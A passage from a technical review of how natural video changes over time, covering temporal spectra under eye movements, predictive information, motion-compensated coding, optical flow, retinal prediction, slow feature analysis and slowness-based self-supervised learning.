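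*Eye movements whiten temporal power spectra during real-world activities* (Montoya, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) used 120-frame-per-second video and eye tracking from five people. Without gaze correction, power fell approximately as 1/w², where w is temporal frequency. Correcting for gaze flattened the spectrum only above about 35 Hz when people walked indoors and above about 20 Hz when they worked at a computer.

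Spatial detail may explain the difference. Montoya and colleagues measured brightness with a spatial resolution of 3 degrees, too coarse to resolve gratings finer than about one cycle per 6 degrees. Niu and colleagues found the flattening at finer spatial scales, where the same head movement produces faster flicker. Analysing both sets of recordings at the same spatial frequencies would test this explanation directly.

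Some of the fast change in the gaze-corrected video could come from the eye tracker. DuTell estimated the tracker's error at 0.5 to 0.6 degrees for an average person, and any jitter in the estimated gaze moves the window from frame to frame. The spectra also include the saccades themselves, during which the brain suppresses much of the visual input. It wasn't clear how much of the flattening affects what people see, so DuTell planned to analyse the intervals between saccades separately.

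Between saccades, eye movements often reduce change in the retinal image. Muller, Matthis and colleagues, in *Retinal motion statistics during natural locomotion*, recorded people walking over surfaces from pavement to rocks. The walkers typically fixed their gaze on a spot on the ground for 200 to 300 milliseconds, rotating their eyes to compensate for their forward movement, then shifted their gaze to a new one. While they held their gaze, the image moved slowly at the centre of vision and faster towards the edges. Average speeds reached 28.8 degrees per second in the lower visual field, where the ground is close, and 13.6 in the upper.

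The centre of a walker's retina receives a series of fairly steady views with abrupt changes between them. A power spectrum averaged over several seconds mixes the steady periods with the jumps. It also discards the phases, as it does for a photograph, so the timing of the jumps is lost. At low enough frequencies, a signal that changes at random in every frame can have as flat a spectrum as one that holds each value for a quarter of a second.

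Even when the camera is still, natural scenes differ in how they change over time. In *Spatiotemporal visual statistics of aquatic environments in the natural habitats of zebrafish*, Cai, Krishna and colleagues (2023) placed stationary cameras in and around shallow water in Assam, India. Power fell with temporal frequency as w^−1.54 on land and w^−1.32 under water, and with spatial frequency as f^−2.40 on land and f^−2.83 under water. The underwater scenes were smoother in space but less steady in time, perhaps because of drifting particles, swimming fish and moving plants. The cameras compressed the video, which can distort a spectrum, so the comparison between habitats is more reliable than the exact exponents.

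### Which findings carry over from film

Dong and Atick's link between motion and flicker should apply well beyond films. It requires a 1/f² spectrum in each frame and motion that stays steady long enough for the pattern to pass. A different camera changes the distribution of velocities but not the geometry that links motion to flicker. The link is harder to apply to saccades, which are so brief that a coarse pattern has no time to drift through a full cycle at a steady speed.

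The inverse-square fall in power with temporal frequency is less general. It describes films at high temporal and low spatial frequencies, and Montoya and colleagues found something close to it in coarse head-mounted video. But it doesn't describe fine detail on a moving retina, and Cai and colleagues' exponents show that it isn't exact even for a stationary camera. Whether it is safe to assume that the brightness at a fixed point changes slowly therefore depends on the viewpoint, the spatial scale and the frame rate.

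Objects persist however the camera moves. Someone who knew the size and direction of an eye movement could predict most of the new image from the old one. A flat spectrum at each retinal location rules out only simple predictions from that location's past brightness.

Klindt and colleagues' distributions fall somewhere in between. Most people who shoot video keep their subject near the middle of the frame, a bias the researchers mention, so its position on the screen changes less. If they had measured position relative to a person's gaze, all objects would have shifted together at each saccade, while their sizes would have changed very little. An α of about 0.5 is therefore a reasonable description of the video that many learning systems train on, but it may not hold for the input to an eye.

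Direct measurements of that input remain scarce. *Retinal Motion Statistics on Crowded Sidewalks* points to one reason: the movement of other pedestrians on the retina is mixed with motion caused by the walker's own movement. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (Greene, Balas and colleagues, 2024) provides more than 240 hours of head-mounted video with gaze and head tracking, from 717 sessions that include sport, housework and travel. This covers far more of daily life than six seated tasks. But the forward-facing camera runs at 30 frames per second and can't capture flicker above 15 Hz, so it misses the range in which Montoya and colleagues saw the spectrum flatten.

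## How far the past narrows the future

The statistics of change describe how scenes usually move, but they don't directly tell us how much an observer can know in advance. For that, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information, the mutual information between a signal's past and its future:

I_pred = H(past) + H(future) − H(past and future together)

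Predictive information is high only when a signal is both varied and regular. Ten fair coin tosses have 10 bits of entropy, the next ten have another 10, and all twenty have 20, so the predictive information is zero (10 + 10 − 20). A lamp that is on one second and off the next is completely predictable, but its predictive information is just one bit (1 + 1 − 1), because all you can learn from its past is whether it is on at odd or even seconds.

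The entropy of a long recording grows roughly in proportion to its length, but the proportional part cancels out of the predictive information. Predictive information therefore grows more slowly than the recording, and the share of the data that helps with prediction falls towards zero.

Suppose a pixel's brightness follows a bell curve, each value depends on earlier ones only through the value just before it, and the correlation between successive frames is 0.99. The mutual information between two such values with correlation ρ is

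I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

The correlation between values k frames apart is 0.99 to the power k, which gives:

| Frames ahead | Correlation | Information | Typical error, as a share of normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 2.83 bits | 14% |
| 10 | 0.904 | 1.23 bits | 43% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.10 bits | 93% |

At 30 frames per second, the last row is just over three seconds ahead, and by then the current value is almost useless for prediction. The bits in the table can't be summed across frames. In a process like this one, the whole past carries exactly as much information about the whole future as one value carries about the next, so the total is 2.83 bits however long the observer watches.

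*How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) points out that a longer past never lowers predictive information. A longer past helps when there is a rule to learn. Bialek and colleagues show that if the rule has K unknown parameters, predictive information grows as (K/2) log₂ N with the number of observations N. If the correlation were the only unknown parameter, watching 10,000 frames instead of 100 would add about 3.3 bits.

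Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion binary units. Total entropy grew linearly with length in all three, but predictive information differed. It stayed constant when the link between neighbours was fixed, and grew logarithmically when the program redrew the link's strength every 400,000 units. It grew faster still, as a power of the length, when distant units were linked too. Natural video may resemble this last chain, since a viewer can keep learning about particular objects, places and people for years.

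### Video coding as a practical measure

An hour of video contains about 108,000 frames, far too few to estimate the entropy of whole frames by counting. Compression gives an indirect measure, as it does for still images.

Engineers recognised the repetition between frames at least as early as 1929, according to Sullivan and Wiegand's *Video Compression*. *Motion-Compensated Television Coding* (1979) credits Mounts with the first real demonstration of a coder that used this repetition, in 1969. The first digital video standard, approved in 1984, repeated the unchanged areas of a picture and sent new data for the rest. This works badly when the camera moves, because nearly every pixel changes.

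Motion compensation deals with this by looking for the same content in a different place. Sullivan and Wiegand (1998), in *Rate-Distortion Optimization for Video Compression*, describe the usual procedure. The encoder divides the new frame into blocks, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, and compares each block with patches of the previous frame. If it allows shifts of up to 16 pixels in each direction, there are 33 × 33, or 1,089, whole-pixel candidates. This search window is a speed limit like the one worked out earlier for a single object. Having found a good match, the encoder sends the shift, or motion vector v, and the decoder copies the patch:

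prediction(s) = previous frame(s − v)

Here s is a pixel's location. The encoder then sends the residual, the difference between the true block and the copied patch, and the decoder adds it:

decoded frame(s) = prediction(s) + residual(s)

Suppose a row of pixels has the values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 50, 50, 50 and the bright bar then moves two pixels to the right. Subtracting the old row from the new one leaves four errors of 150. Shifting the old row by a motion vector of 2 before subtracting leaves a residual of zero, or a small constant if the light has also brightened slightly. Specifying one of 1,089 possible vectors takes about 10 bits even if all are equally likely, while 256 uncompressed pixels take 2,048 bits. Encoders usually round the residual to save more bits, which loses some accuracy.

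The encoder sends new content for blocks with no good match and a very short "skip" code for blocks that haven't changed. Sullivan and Wiegand added these features one at a time on two test clips. On a calm videophone clip of a mother and daughter, most of the saving came from skipping unchanged blocks. On a shaky hand-held clip of a foreman, skipping hardly helped and motion compensation gave the largest saving.

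Sapunov (2026), in a tutorial for a video-software company, estimates that predicting between frames typically makes video at least three times smaller than coding each frame alone. An illustration in TV Technology's *SPECIAL REPORT* shows a more than tenfold saving, with 15 frames taking 600 kilobytes when coded separately and under 60 with prediction. The saving depends heavily on how exactly the decoder must reproduce the picture. With the lossless method in *NeuralLVC* (2026), static regions of a coastguard clip still took about 28% of their original size, probably because camera noise is new in every frame. Smith and Villasenor, in *JPEG-2000 Rate Control for Digital Cinema*, report that prediction saves considerably less for film scanned at high resolution and stored at cinema quality, probably because film grain is equally unpredictable.

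Memory also matters. Sullivan and Wiegand report that searching 50 earlier frames instead of one reduced the bit rate by a further 23% on the foreman clip and 17% on the videophone clip. A model by da Cunha, Do and Vetterli (2007), in *On the Information Rates of the Plenoptic Function*, shows how older frames can help. A camera moves one pixel left or right at each step along an endless wall of unrelated pixels. If each frame is wide enough to reveal the direction of each step, the minimum number of bits per frame is approximately

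(1 − 2p) H(X) + H(p)

where p is the chance of a step in the less common direction, H(X) is the entropy of a wall pixel and H(p) is the entropy of a step. The first term pays for newly revealed wall and the second for the camera's motion. With 8-bit pixels and frames 100 pixels wide, coding each frame alone takes 800 bits. If left and right are equally likely, the minimum is one bit, because the camera keeps returning to wall it has already filmed. A coder that remembers only the last frame needs about 9 bits, since it has to pay for the pixel at the edge every time.

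In real video, the scene changes as well as the camera's position. When da Cunha and colleagues let the wall change over time, the usual combination of motion compensation and residuals used considerably more bits than the theoretical minimum. File sizes therefore tend to understate how predictable a video is.

### Optical flow

Optical flow methods estimate a motion vector for every pixel instead of every block. They assume brightness constancy, meaning that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. If the point moves by (u, v) between frames, then

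I(x + u, y + v, t + 1) = I(x, y, t)

For small movements this becomes

I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0

where I_x and I_y are the slopes of brightness across and down the image, and I_t is its change over time. If brightness rises by 10 grey levels per pixel to the right and the value at a fixed point falls by 20 per frame, the pattern is moving right at 2 pixels per frame. On a vertical edge, I_y is zero, so v could be anything. There is one equation per pixel for two unknowns.

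A second assumption, that neighbouring points move alike, fills the gap. Berthold Horn and Brian Schunck combined the two in 1981 by minimising

E = Σ (I_x u + I_y v + I_t)² + α² Σ ( |∇u|² + |∇v|² )

The first sum penalises changes in brightness along the motion, and the second penalises differences in motion between neighbours. Together they express spatiotemporal coherence as a prior. Minimising E gives the most probable motion if errors in brightness and differences in motion both follow bell curves. The parameter α sets how much weight the smoothness assumption gets.

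The squared penalty fits badly where one object passes in front of another. As with change over time, it favours many small differences over one large jump, so the method blurs the sudden change in speed at the edge of a moving car. An absolute penalty would allow a sharp boundary.

Video encoders contain a similar prior. Small blocks often match several patches about equally well, which makes the motion vectors erratic. Encoders therefore minimise the prediction error plus a multiple of the bits needed to send the vector. Some standards predict each vector from its neighbours, so a vector that agrees with them takes fewer bits to send. Sullivan and Wiegand note that this kind of penalty can regularise the estimated motion.

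### Predictive information in the retina

In *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013), Palmer, Marre and colleagues measured how well a salamander retina's activity predicts its own later activity. They placed a piece of retina on a grid of 252 electrodes, projected films onto the retina and recorded spikes, the electrical pulses that its output cells send to the brain. In a sixtieth of a second, a cell nearly always fires once or not at all, so the state of nine cells can be written as a nine-digit binary word. Palmer and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the word at one moment and the word some time later.

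The natural film, which showed fish feeding in a tank with swaying plants, produced the most predictable retinal activity. Larger groups of cells carried information about their own activity hundreds of milliseconds ahead. With a randomly flickering checkerboard, predictability disappeared within a few frames, and a single bar with partly random motion gave intermediate results. The checkerboard result counts against the idea that the retina's internal dynamics make its activity predictable whatever the film. But the natural film was a single 19-second clip shown 102 times, so other scenes might give quite different amounts of predictability.

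They also tested whether the cells select the most useful information about the bar. The bar had inertia, so its position and velocity together contained all the information available for predicting its path. In one calculated example, 0.42 bits about the past gave 0.40 bits about the future if they mainly described position, but only 0.18 if they mainly described velocity. To measure what real cells captured, the team made 30 future paths and gave each 100 pasts, so if activity before a future began was specific to that future, it had to be predictive.

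*Optimal prediction and natural scene statistics in the retina* (Salisbury and Palmer, 2015) reports that one group of five retinal cells carried 0.11 bits about the past, which permits at most 0.097 bits about the future. The group reached 98% of that limit, with an uncertainty of 39 percentage points. Each of the 53 recorded cells belonged to at least one group near its limit. Choosing the best of many groups with errors this large tends to exaggerate their efficiency. But in the same study, model cells that filtered the image and applied a simple firing rule did worse than the best real groups.

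These results fit poorly with the idea that the retina works like a video encoder and sends only the unpredictable parts of its input. Salisbury and Palmer point out that, in an environment with stable statistics, the output of a perfect code of that kind would carry no information about its own future. The salamander's cells kept a good deal of this information. Unlike a video encoder, which only has to let the receiver rebuild the picture, an animal has to act on what will happen next.

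### What the past leaves open

Occlusion limits prediction even over a single frame. When a pedestrian walks past a shop window, the previous frame doesn't show the part of the display that is about to appear. If two objects are about to overlap, the previous frame may not show which is nearer. A cut removes most of the information that the previous frame would otherwise give about the next one. But films often cut back to an earlier shot, and an encoder that has kept the older frames can then use them for prediction.

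Chaos limits prediction over longer periods because small errors grow exponentially. If an error of 1 millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a metre after ten seconds. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten seconds. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that an observer who can't follow a chaotic system's path can still learn how often it visits each state. For example, we can be fairly sure what a river will look like in a minute, even though we can't say where a particular ripple will be.

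People and animals add uncertainty because their choices can't be foreseen from the video. Ditria and Drummond (2023) observe in *Long-Term Prediction of Natural Video Sequences with Robust Video Predictors* that the number of possible futures of a video grows exponentially with time. A walker who turns left or right at each of ten corners has 1,024 possible routes. But habits make the future much narrower than a count of possibilities suggests. If the walker takes the usual turning 90% of the time, each choice has only 0.47 bits of entropy, and the uncertainty over all ten is equivalent to about 26 equally likely routes.

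### Why averaging produces blur

When several futures are possible, a predictor trained on squared error averages them. Suppose a white ball on a black screen will appear at either the left or the right pixel with equal chance. With white as 1 and black as 0, the next picture is (1, 0) or (0, 1). Always predicting (1, 0) gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1. Predicting (½, ½) gives an error of ½ every time. Training therefore favours two grey balls, although no real frame contains them. After three such two-way splits, the prediction could contain eight balls, each an eighth as bright as the original. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) describes the resulting blur as most visible over long periods.

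Using absolute error doesn't solve the problem, because it is minimised by predicting the median value of each pixel. If the ball has three equally likely positions, each of those positions is black two thirds of the time, so the best prediction is an empty screen.

A better approach is to predict a probability for each future and score the predictor by −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. A predictor that assigns a probability of one half to each side then scores one bit, which is the true uncertainty, and a sample from its prediction shows a whole ball. The probabilities have to apply to complete pictures, because if each pixel had an independent 50% chance of being white, a quarter of the samples would show two balls and another quarter would show none.

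Fiquet and Simoncelli (2024), in *Video prediction using score-based conditional density estimation*, obtained such samples from a network that removes noise. During training, the network receives two clean frames, c, and a noisy version of the next one, y, and learns to estimate the clean next frame, x. Its training objective is still squared error, so its best output is an average:

E[x | y, c] = y + σ² ∇ log p(y | c)

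Here σ is the noise level. The second term, the network's correction to y, points towards more probable frames. To generate a frame, the program starts from noise, takes a small step in that direction, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. The overall noise level falls as it does so.

In a one-dimensional version, the ball's position is −1 or +1 with equal chance, and the best estimate from a noisy observation y is tanh(y/σ²), where σ is the noise level. With y = 0.3 and σ = 3, the estimate is 0.03, close to the middle. With the same y and σ = 0.5, it is 0.83. So the early steps barely favour either side, but as the noise falls, a small chance drift to the right becomes a clear choice of the right side.

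Fiquet and Simoncelli tested this on videos of two moving discs, a simplified moving version of the dead-leaves model. When equal discs were about to overlap, a single pass through the network blurred the two possible outcomes together. Repeated steps gave sharp frames, with each disc in front about half the time. Larger discs were nearer in the training videos, and the network put a disc in front more often the larger it was relative to the other. The network received only two past frames, so discs hidden in both tended to vanish or come back distorted, an early example of the errors that build up in long generated videos. Some later methods predict a representation instead of pixels, so they don't have to draw every detail.

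### Information that a predictor can use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents, since someone with enough computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to an ordinary reader. To account for this, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a set V of allowed predictors. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average score that any of them can reach:

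H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(Y | X) ]

Usable information is the improvement that X brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Suppose two lamps are each on or off at random, and a third lights up in the next frame if exactly one of them is on. The first two lamps determine the third, so the mutual information is one bit. A predictor that can only give each lamp a weight and add the results does no better than guessing, so the usable information is zero for that predictor. If another program first computes whether the two lamps differ, the same predictor can use the full bit.

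Processing can never increase mutual information, but here it increased usable information from zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues argue that this is why learning a representation can be worthwhile even though everything in it was already in the pixels. For linear predictors that assume bell-curve errors of fixed size, usable information is proportional to the share of variance explained. In the earlier pixel example, that share is about 98% when predicting one frame ahead.

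Mutual information can far exceed usable information. Suppose a cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator produces a flickering checkerboard. Anyone who knew the generator's starting number could predict every square, but no efficient program without it could do noticeably better than chance.

Finzi and colleagues separate this kind of apparent randomness from structure that a learner with limited computing power can absorb. They call the amount of such structure epiplexity. A rough measure of it is the area between a model's prediction loss curve during training and the curve's final level. Bialek and colleagues had found a similar relationship for an ideal learner, whose excess prediction loss, summed over all observations, gives the predictive information. Intact animal photographs have much higher epiplexity than smooth colour gradients, which contain little to learn, or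 animal photographs with shuffled pixels, in which almost nothing is learnable.

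## Learning features that change slowly

The causes behind a video usually change more slowly than its pixels, so a learner may find the features that matter, without labels, by finding those that change least. *Slow feature analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) turned this idea into a problem with an exact solution.

The method takes an input signal x(t), such as the pixels of each video frame, and looks for functions gⱼ whose outputs yⱼ(t) = gⱼ(x(t)) change as slowly as possible. It minimises

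Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨ẏⱼ²⟩

subject to

⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0  (zero mean)

⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1  (unit variance)

⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for every i < j  (decorrelation)

The angle brackets mean an average over time and the dot means a rate of change, which for video is the difference between successive frames.

The unit-variance constraint prevents collapse to a constant output, which has no variance. It also stops the method from lowering Δ by shrinking the output, since halving any signal divides its Δ by four. The zero-mean constraint makes the mean square equal to the variance. Without it, a constant output of 1 would have a mean square of 1 and the lowest possible Δ, zero. Decorrelation stops the second feature from being a copy of the first. Each new feature is the slowest that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, so the features are ordered from slowest to fastest.

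The functions can use only the current input, so they cannot produce slow outputs by averaging over time. A ten-second average of video frames, for example, changes slowly but is blurred and delayed. *Slow Feature Analysis* (Escalante-B. and Wiskott, 2012) points out that time order matters only during training, and afterwards the learned functions can process a single image.

### Separating two sine waves

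Take two signals with unit variance:

s₁ = √2 sin t and s₂ = √2 sin 10t

Their rates of change are √2 cos t and 10√2 cos 10t, so their Δ values are 1 and 100. Suppose two sensors each record a mixture of them, produced by a 45-degree rotation:

x₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and x₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Both recordings have a Δ of (1 + 100)/2, or 50.5, so neither looks slow. The average product of their rates of change is (1 − 100)/2, or −49.5. For an output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose squared weights add up to 1,

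Δ(y) = 50.5 − 99 w₁w₂

This is smallest when both weights are 1/√2, which gives a Δ of 1 and an output of exactly s₁. The only remaining direction whose output is uncorrelated with the first has weights of −1/√2 and 1/√2, which give a Δ of 100 and an output of s₂. The method recovered both sources without using the angle of the rotation or the fact that the sources are sine waves. If the sources had been equally slow, every choice of weights would have given the same Δ, and slowness could not have separated them.

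The example is easy because a rotation leaves the recordings uncorrelated and with unit variance. Real recordings need a first step called whitening, which finds uncorrelated combinations of the inputs and divides each by its standard deviation. After that, any set of weights whose squares add up to 1 gives an output with unit variance, and only the right rotation remains to be found. A principal component analysis of the rates of change finds it, by picking out the directions in which they vary least. Berkes and Wiskott (2003), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, write the two steps as one generalised eigenvalue problem:

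A w = λ B w, where A = ⟨ẋẋᵀ⟩ and B = ⟨xxᵀ⟩

Each eigenvector w is a set of weights, and its eigenvalue λ is the Δ of the resulting feature. In the example, B is the identity matrix and the eigenvalues are 1 and 100. Finding the eigenvectors is ordinary linear algebra, so the method always finds the best solution among the candidate functions, whereas most neural network training can get stuck on a worse one.

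### Adding products of pixels

Weighted sums of pixels are often not enough to extract slowly changing features. Suppose a striped pattern drifts past two filters with the same stripes, offset by a quarter of a cycle. Their outputs are c cos 10t and c sin 10t, where c is the pattern's contrast. Every weighted sum of the two oscillates as fast as the outputs themselves, but the sum of their squares is c², which changes only when the contrast does.

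To find features like this, the method first adds terms to the input, such as the square of each value and the product of each pair, and then solves the same eigenvalue problem on the longer list. The list grows quickly with the number of inputs. Berkes and Wiskott began with 512 pixel values, from two successive frames of 16 by 16 pixels, and had to compress them to 100 numbers before the expansion, which still gave 5,150 terms.

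Berkes and Wiskott made their training sequences by sliding, rotating and zooming a small window over 36 photographs, for 250,000 frames. Of the 100 slowest features, 98 responded best to a striped patch at a particular scale, and their responses barely changed when the stripes shifted. Complex cells in the visual cortex behave similarly, while the elements that Olshausen and Field obtained from sparse coding resemble simple cells, which are sensitive to the exact position of an edge. Some features also preferred one direction of motion. However, Berkes and Wiskott chose the movements themselves, and nothing in their sequences moved independently of the rest of the picture, so the results apply more to changes in viewpoint than to objects moving within a scene.

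Large images need a hierarchy, in which one layer finds slow features in small patches and the next layer combines them. Wiskott and Sejnowski trained such a network on simple one-dimensional objects. The same network learned invariance to position, size, rotation or contrast, depending only on which of these varied in the training sequences. It generalised to new objects after training on a few, but did worse when it had to learn several invariances at once.

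The order of a sequence determines which features change slowly, so an experimenter can choose which feature a network learns by arranging the data. Escalante-B. and Wiskott describe a network trained on computer-generated faces arranged by age, so that age changed more slowly than anything else. A small classifier using the three slowest outputs then estimated age with a typical error of 3.8 years, compared with 13.8 years for guessing. The method still relied heavily on labels, because someone needed to know the ages to arrange the faces.

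In another example, a simple rule with a slowly drifting hidden parameter generated a chaotic series of numbers that jumped about at every step. Given ten successive values at a time, slow feature analysis produced an output that correlated at 0.96 with the hidden parameter.

### The trace rule

Földiák's network of 1991 learned to ignore position with a much simpler procedure. In Hebbian learning, a connection strengthens when its input and the receiving unit are active together. Földiák replaced the unit's current activity y with a trace ȳ, a running average that fades over time:

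ȳ(t) = β ȳ(t−1) + (1 − β) y(t)

Δw ∝ x(t) ȳ(t)

Here Δw is the change in a connection's weight, x is its input and β sets how slowly the trace fades.

Suppose a unit responds to a vertical line at position 1 but not at position 2. With β at ½, the trace is 0.5 when the line is at position 1 and 0.25 when it moves to position 2. The connection from position 2 therefore strengthens even though the unit is silent, whereas ordinary Hebbian learning would leave it unchanged. After enough sweeps, the unit responds to the line in both places. The trace also links the last view of one object to the first view of the next, so the rule works only if objects usually stay in view for longer than the trace takes to fade. Rolls and Milward (2000) used a trace rule of this kind in VisNet, a layered network that learns to recognise objects from sequences of changing views.

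Sprekeler, Michaelis and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness*, showed that the trace rule and slow feature analysis have nearly the same objective. If P(ν) is the share of the output's power at frequency ν, then Δ is the sum of ν²P(ν). The shares add up to 1, so minimising Δ is equivalent to maximising

Σ (ν²_max − ν²) P(ν)

where ν_max is the highest frequency present. This weights low frequencies most heavily, so it measures the variance of the output after a filter has removed the fast changes. Hebbian learning maximises the variance of a unit's output, and applied to filtered signals it therefore finds the slowest feature.

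The trace rule's filter has a different shape, with weights proportional to 1/(γ² + ν²), where γ is the rate at which the trace fades. For the two sine waves, slow feature analysis has weights of 99 and 0, while the trace rule with γ = 1 has weights of 1/2 and 1/101. Both select the slow wave. The equivalence holds only for whitened inputs and a weight vector of fixed length, because otherwise a strong fast input can outweigh a weak slow one. The filter acts only during learning, so the trained unit still responds immediately.

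### Penalties instead of constraints

Exact constraints are hard to enforce in large neural networks, which learn from small batches of data. *Temporal Regularized Learning* (Wiest, 2026) replaces them with three penalties. The first penalises the squared change between successive outputs, the second penalises any unit whose variance falls below a target, and the third penalises correlation between units. Each unit keeps running averages of its own activity, so the network can learn from one input at a time.

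Wiest tested this on handwritten digits, presented in runs of 16 examples of the same digit. A linear probe, which is a small classifier trained on the frozen representation, then identified 96.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 90.1% for ordinary slow feature analysis and 95.1% for an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network's score leaves so little room for improvement that we can't learn much from this test about how useful slowness is. The test does support the need for constraints, because the network collapsed or its activity grew out of control without the variance and covariance terms.

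The shape of the penalty on change seems to matter less. Struckmeier, Tiwari and Kyrki (2020), in *Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression*, compared several penalties, including absolute change, squared change and one based on Klindt and colleagues' heavy-tailed distributions. Networks with a slowness penalty did as well as or better than those without one, but no single penalty was best on every task.

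### Slowness as a comparison between frames

A contrastive loss prevents collapse by comparing frames that are close in time with frames that are not. In *Unsupervised Learning of Spatiotemporally Coherent Metrics*, Goroshin and colleagues considered an early version of this. For two frames with representations z and z′, the loss is

‖z − z′‖ if the frames are adjacent

max(0, m − ‖z − z′‖) if they are not

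The second line pushes frames apart until they are separated by at least a distance m. A network trained this way on 8,100 images of a toy plane turning about two axes arranged the images on a flat map whose two directions matched the two angles, without being given the angles.

This loss did less well on about 150,000 frames from YouTube. The team compared it with a slowness penalty on a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a sparse code. They found each image's nearest neighbours in the learned representation and calculated two scores. The first measured how often the neighbours came from the same scene. The second used a separate set of photographs and measured how often the neighbours showed the same kind of object.

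| Two-layer network | Same scene | Same kind of object |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 0.378 | 0.268 |
| Reconstruction, sparsity and slowness | 0.300 | 0.310 |

The representation that was better at grouping frames from the same scene was worse at grouping objects. Telling scenes apart can be too easy, since a count of the colours in each frame is often enough. A fixed background also changes at least as slowly as the object in front of it, so training for slowness does not favour features of the object. Goroshin and colleagues suggested penalising acceleration instead of speed, which would allow features to change steadily.

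Newer contrastive methods compare each frame with many others at once. If q is the representation of one frame, k₊ that of a frame close to it in time and k₀, k₁, … those of all the candidates, including k₊, the loss is

L = −ln [ exp(sim(q, k₊)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sim(q, kᵢ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates close candidates from distant ones. Suppose τ is 0.1, the matching frame has a similarity of 0.9 and two unrelated frames have similarities of 0.5. The match then gets 96% of the total and the loss is 0.04. A collapsed encoder would make all three similarities equal, so its loss would be ln 3, or 1.10.

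*Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2025) applies this loss to neighbouring camera frames in a model of how toddlers learn to see. Standard image training instead matches two altered copies of a single photograph, for example one flipped and one recoloured. A few seconds of video can often show the back of a cup as well as the front, which altering a photograph can't do.

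### Five months of head-mounted video

*Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (Schaumlöffel, Aubret et al., 2026) reports the largest test of this idea on everyday human experience. The team extracted about 64 million frames from 3,600 hours of video recorded by head-mounted cameras on 931 people. Because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, the team cropped each frame to a square around the point where the wearer was looking. They had eye-tracking data for only 45 hours of the video and used a model to predict gaze for the rest.

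Each matched pair was two crops from the same recording, taken up to 3 seconds apart for a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) and up to 1 second apart for a vision transformer. The comparison networks saw whole frames and matched only altered copies of the same frame. Linear probes then tested what each network had learned.

With the ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 80.1% on COIL100, which shows 100 objects from many angles. The probe trained on only one picture of each object. On ImageNet, which requires sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, accuracy went from 49.5% to 49.6%.

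These comparisons changed the cropping and the matching together. The appendix contains the results needed to separate them, all for the ResNet-50:

| Test (% correct) | Neither | Crop only | Slowness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL100, objects from new angles | 64.5 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 80.1 |
| CORe50, objects on new backgrounds | 22.8 | 17.0 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Fine-grained categories, mean of five tests | 33.8 | 34.9 | 33.8 | 38.4 |
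| ImageNet | 49.5 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Places365, types of scene | 43.0 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

On COIL100, slowness added about 11 points with or without cropping, and cropping added about 5, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from slowness. On fine-grained tests, such as telling car models or flower species apart, slowness helped only when the images were cropped. Perhaps this is because two whole frames a few seconds apart mainly share the room, while two crops around the gaze are more likely to share an object. Scene recognition gained from slowness but lost about as much from cropping, which removes most of the scene.

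I'd be wrong to treat every difference of a point or two as real.

When the team trained networks on three small random subsets of the videos, average scores typically varied by 1.5 to 2.8 points between subsets. Networks trained on all the video should vary less, but only the COIL100 result is too large for this kind of noise to explain.

ImageNet accuracy probably stayed flat because slowness over a few seconds of video provides good evidence that two views show the same object, but little evidence that two different objects belong to the same category. As a mug turns, moves and passes into shadow, its different views become matched pairs, but both views in a pair show the same mug. With the vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy was highest without slowness, at 50.4%, and fell to 48.1% with a 3-second window.

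Longer windows also pair different things that appear together. Someone cooking looks at a knife and then at a chopping board, and the loss pulls their representations together. This helps the network learn that both belong in a kitchen, but doesn't help it tell them apart. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared the similarities between objects in each network with how often those objects appear together in photographs. For the vision transformer, slowness raised the agreement from 0.41 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

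Object recognition also improved when the team excluded pairs within the window that were separated by the fastest gaze movements, so that both crops came from the same fixation. This fits the recordings of walkers, who held their gaze steady between abrupt shifts.

### Sparse features that flicker

Slowness can also improve the features that researchers use to interpret a trained network. A sparse autoencoder represents the network's activity as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each element will stand for something recognisable, such as a hand. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to video. Their dictionary had 6,144 elements, and the autoencoder kept only the 64 most active for each patch of each frame.

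The features in the sparse code flickered from frame to frame. The correlation between a feature's value in one frame and the next averaged only 0.277, compared with 0.435 in the original network, an image model called DINOv2. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in one frame, absent in the next and active again two frames later.

Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this to the hard cut-off. Suppose an autoencoder keeps the two strongest of three features, with strengths of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. The code is (5.0, 3.1, 0). If the last two strengths become 3.0 and 3.1, the code becomes (5.0, 0, 3.1). A tiny change in the input has switched the second feature off and the third on.

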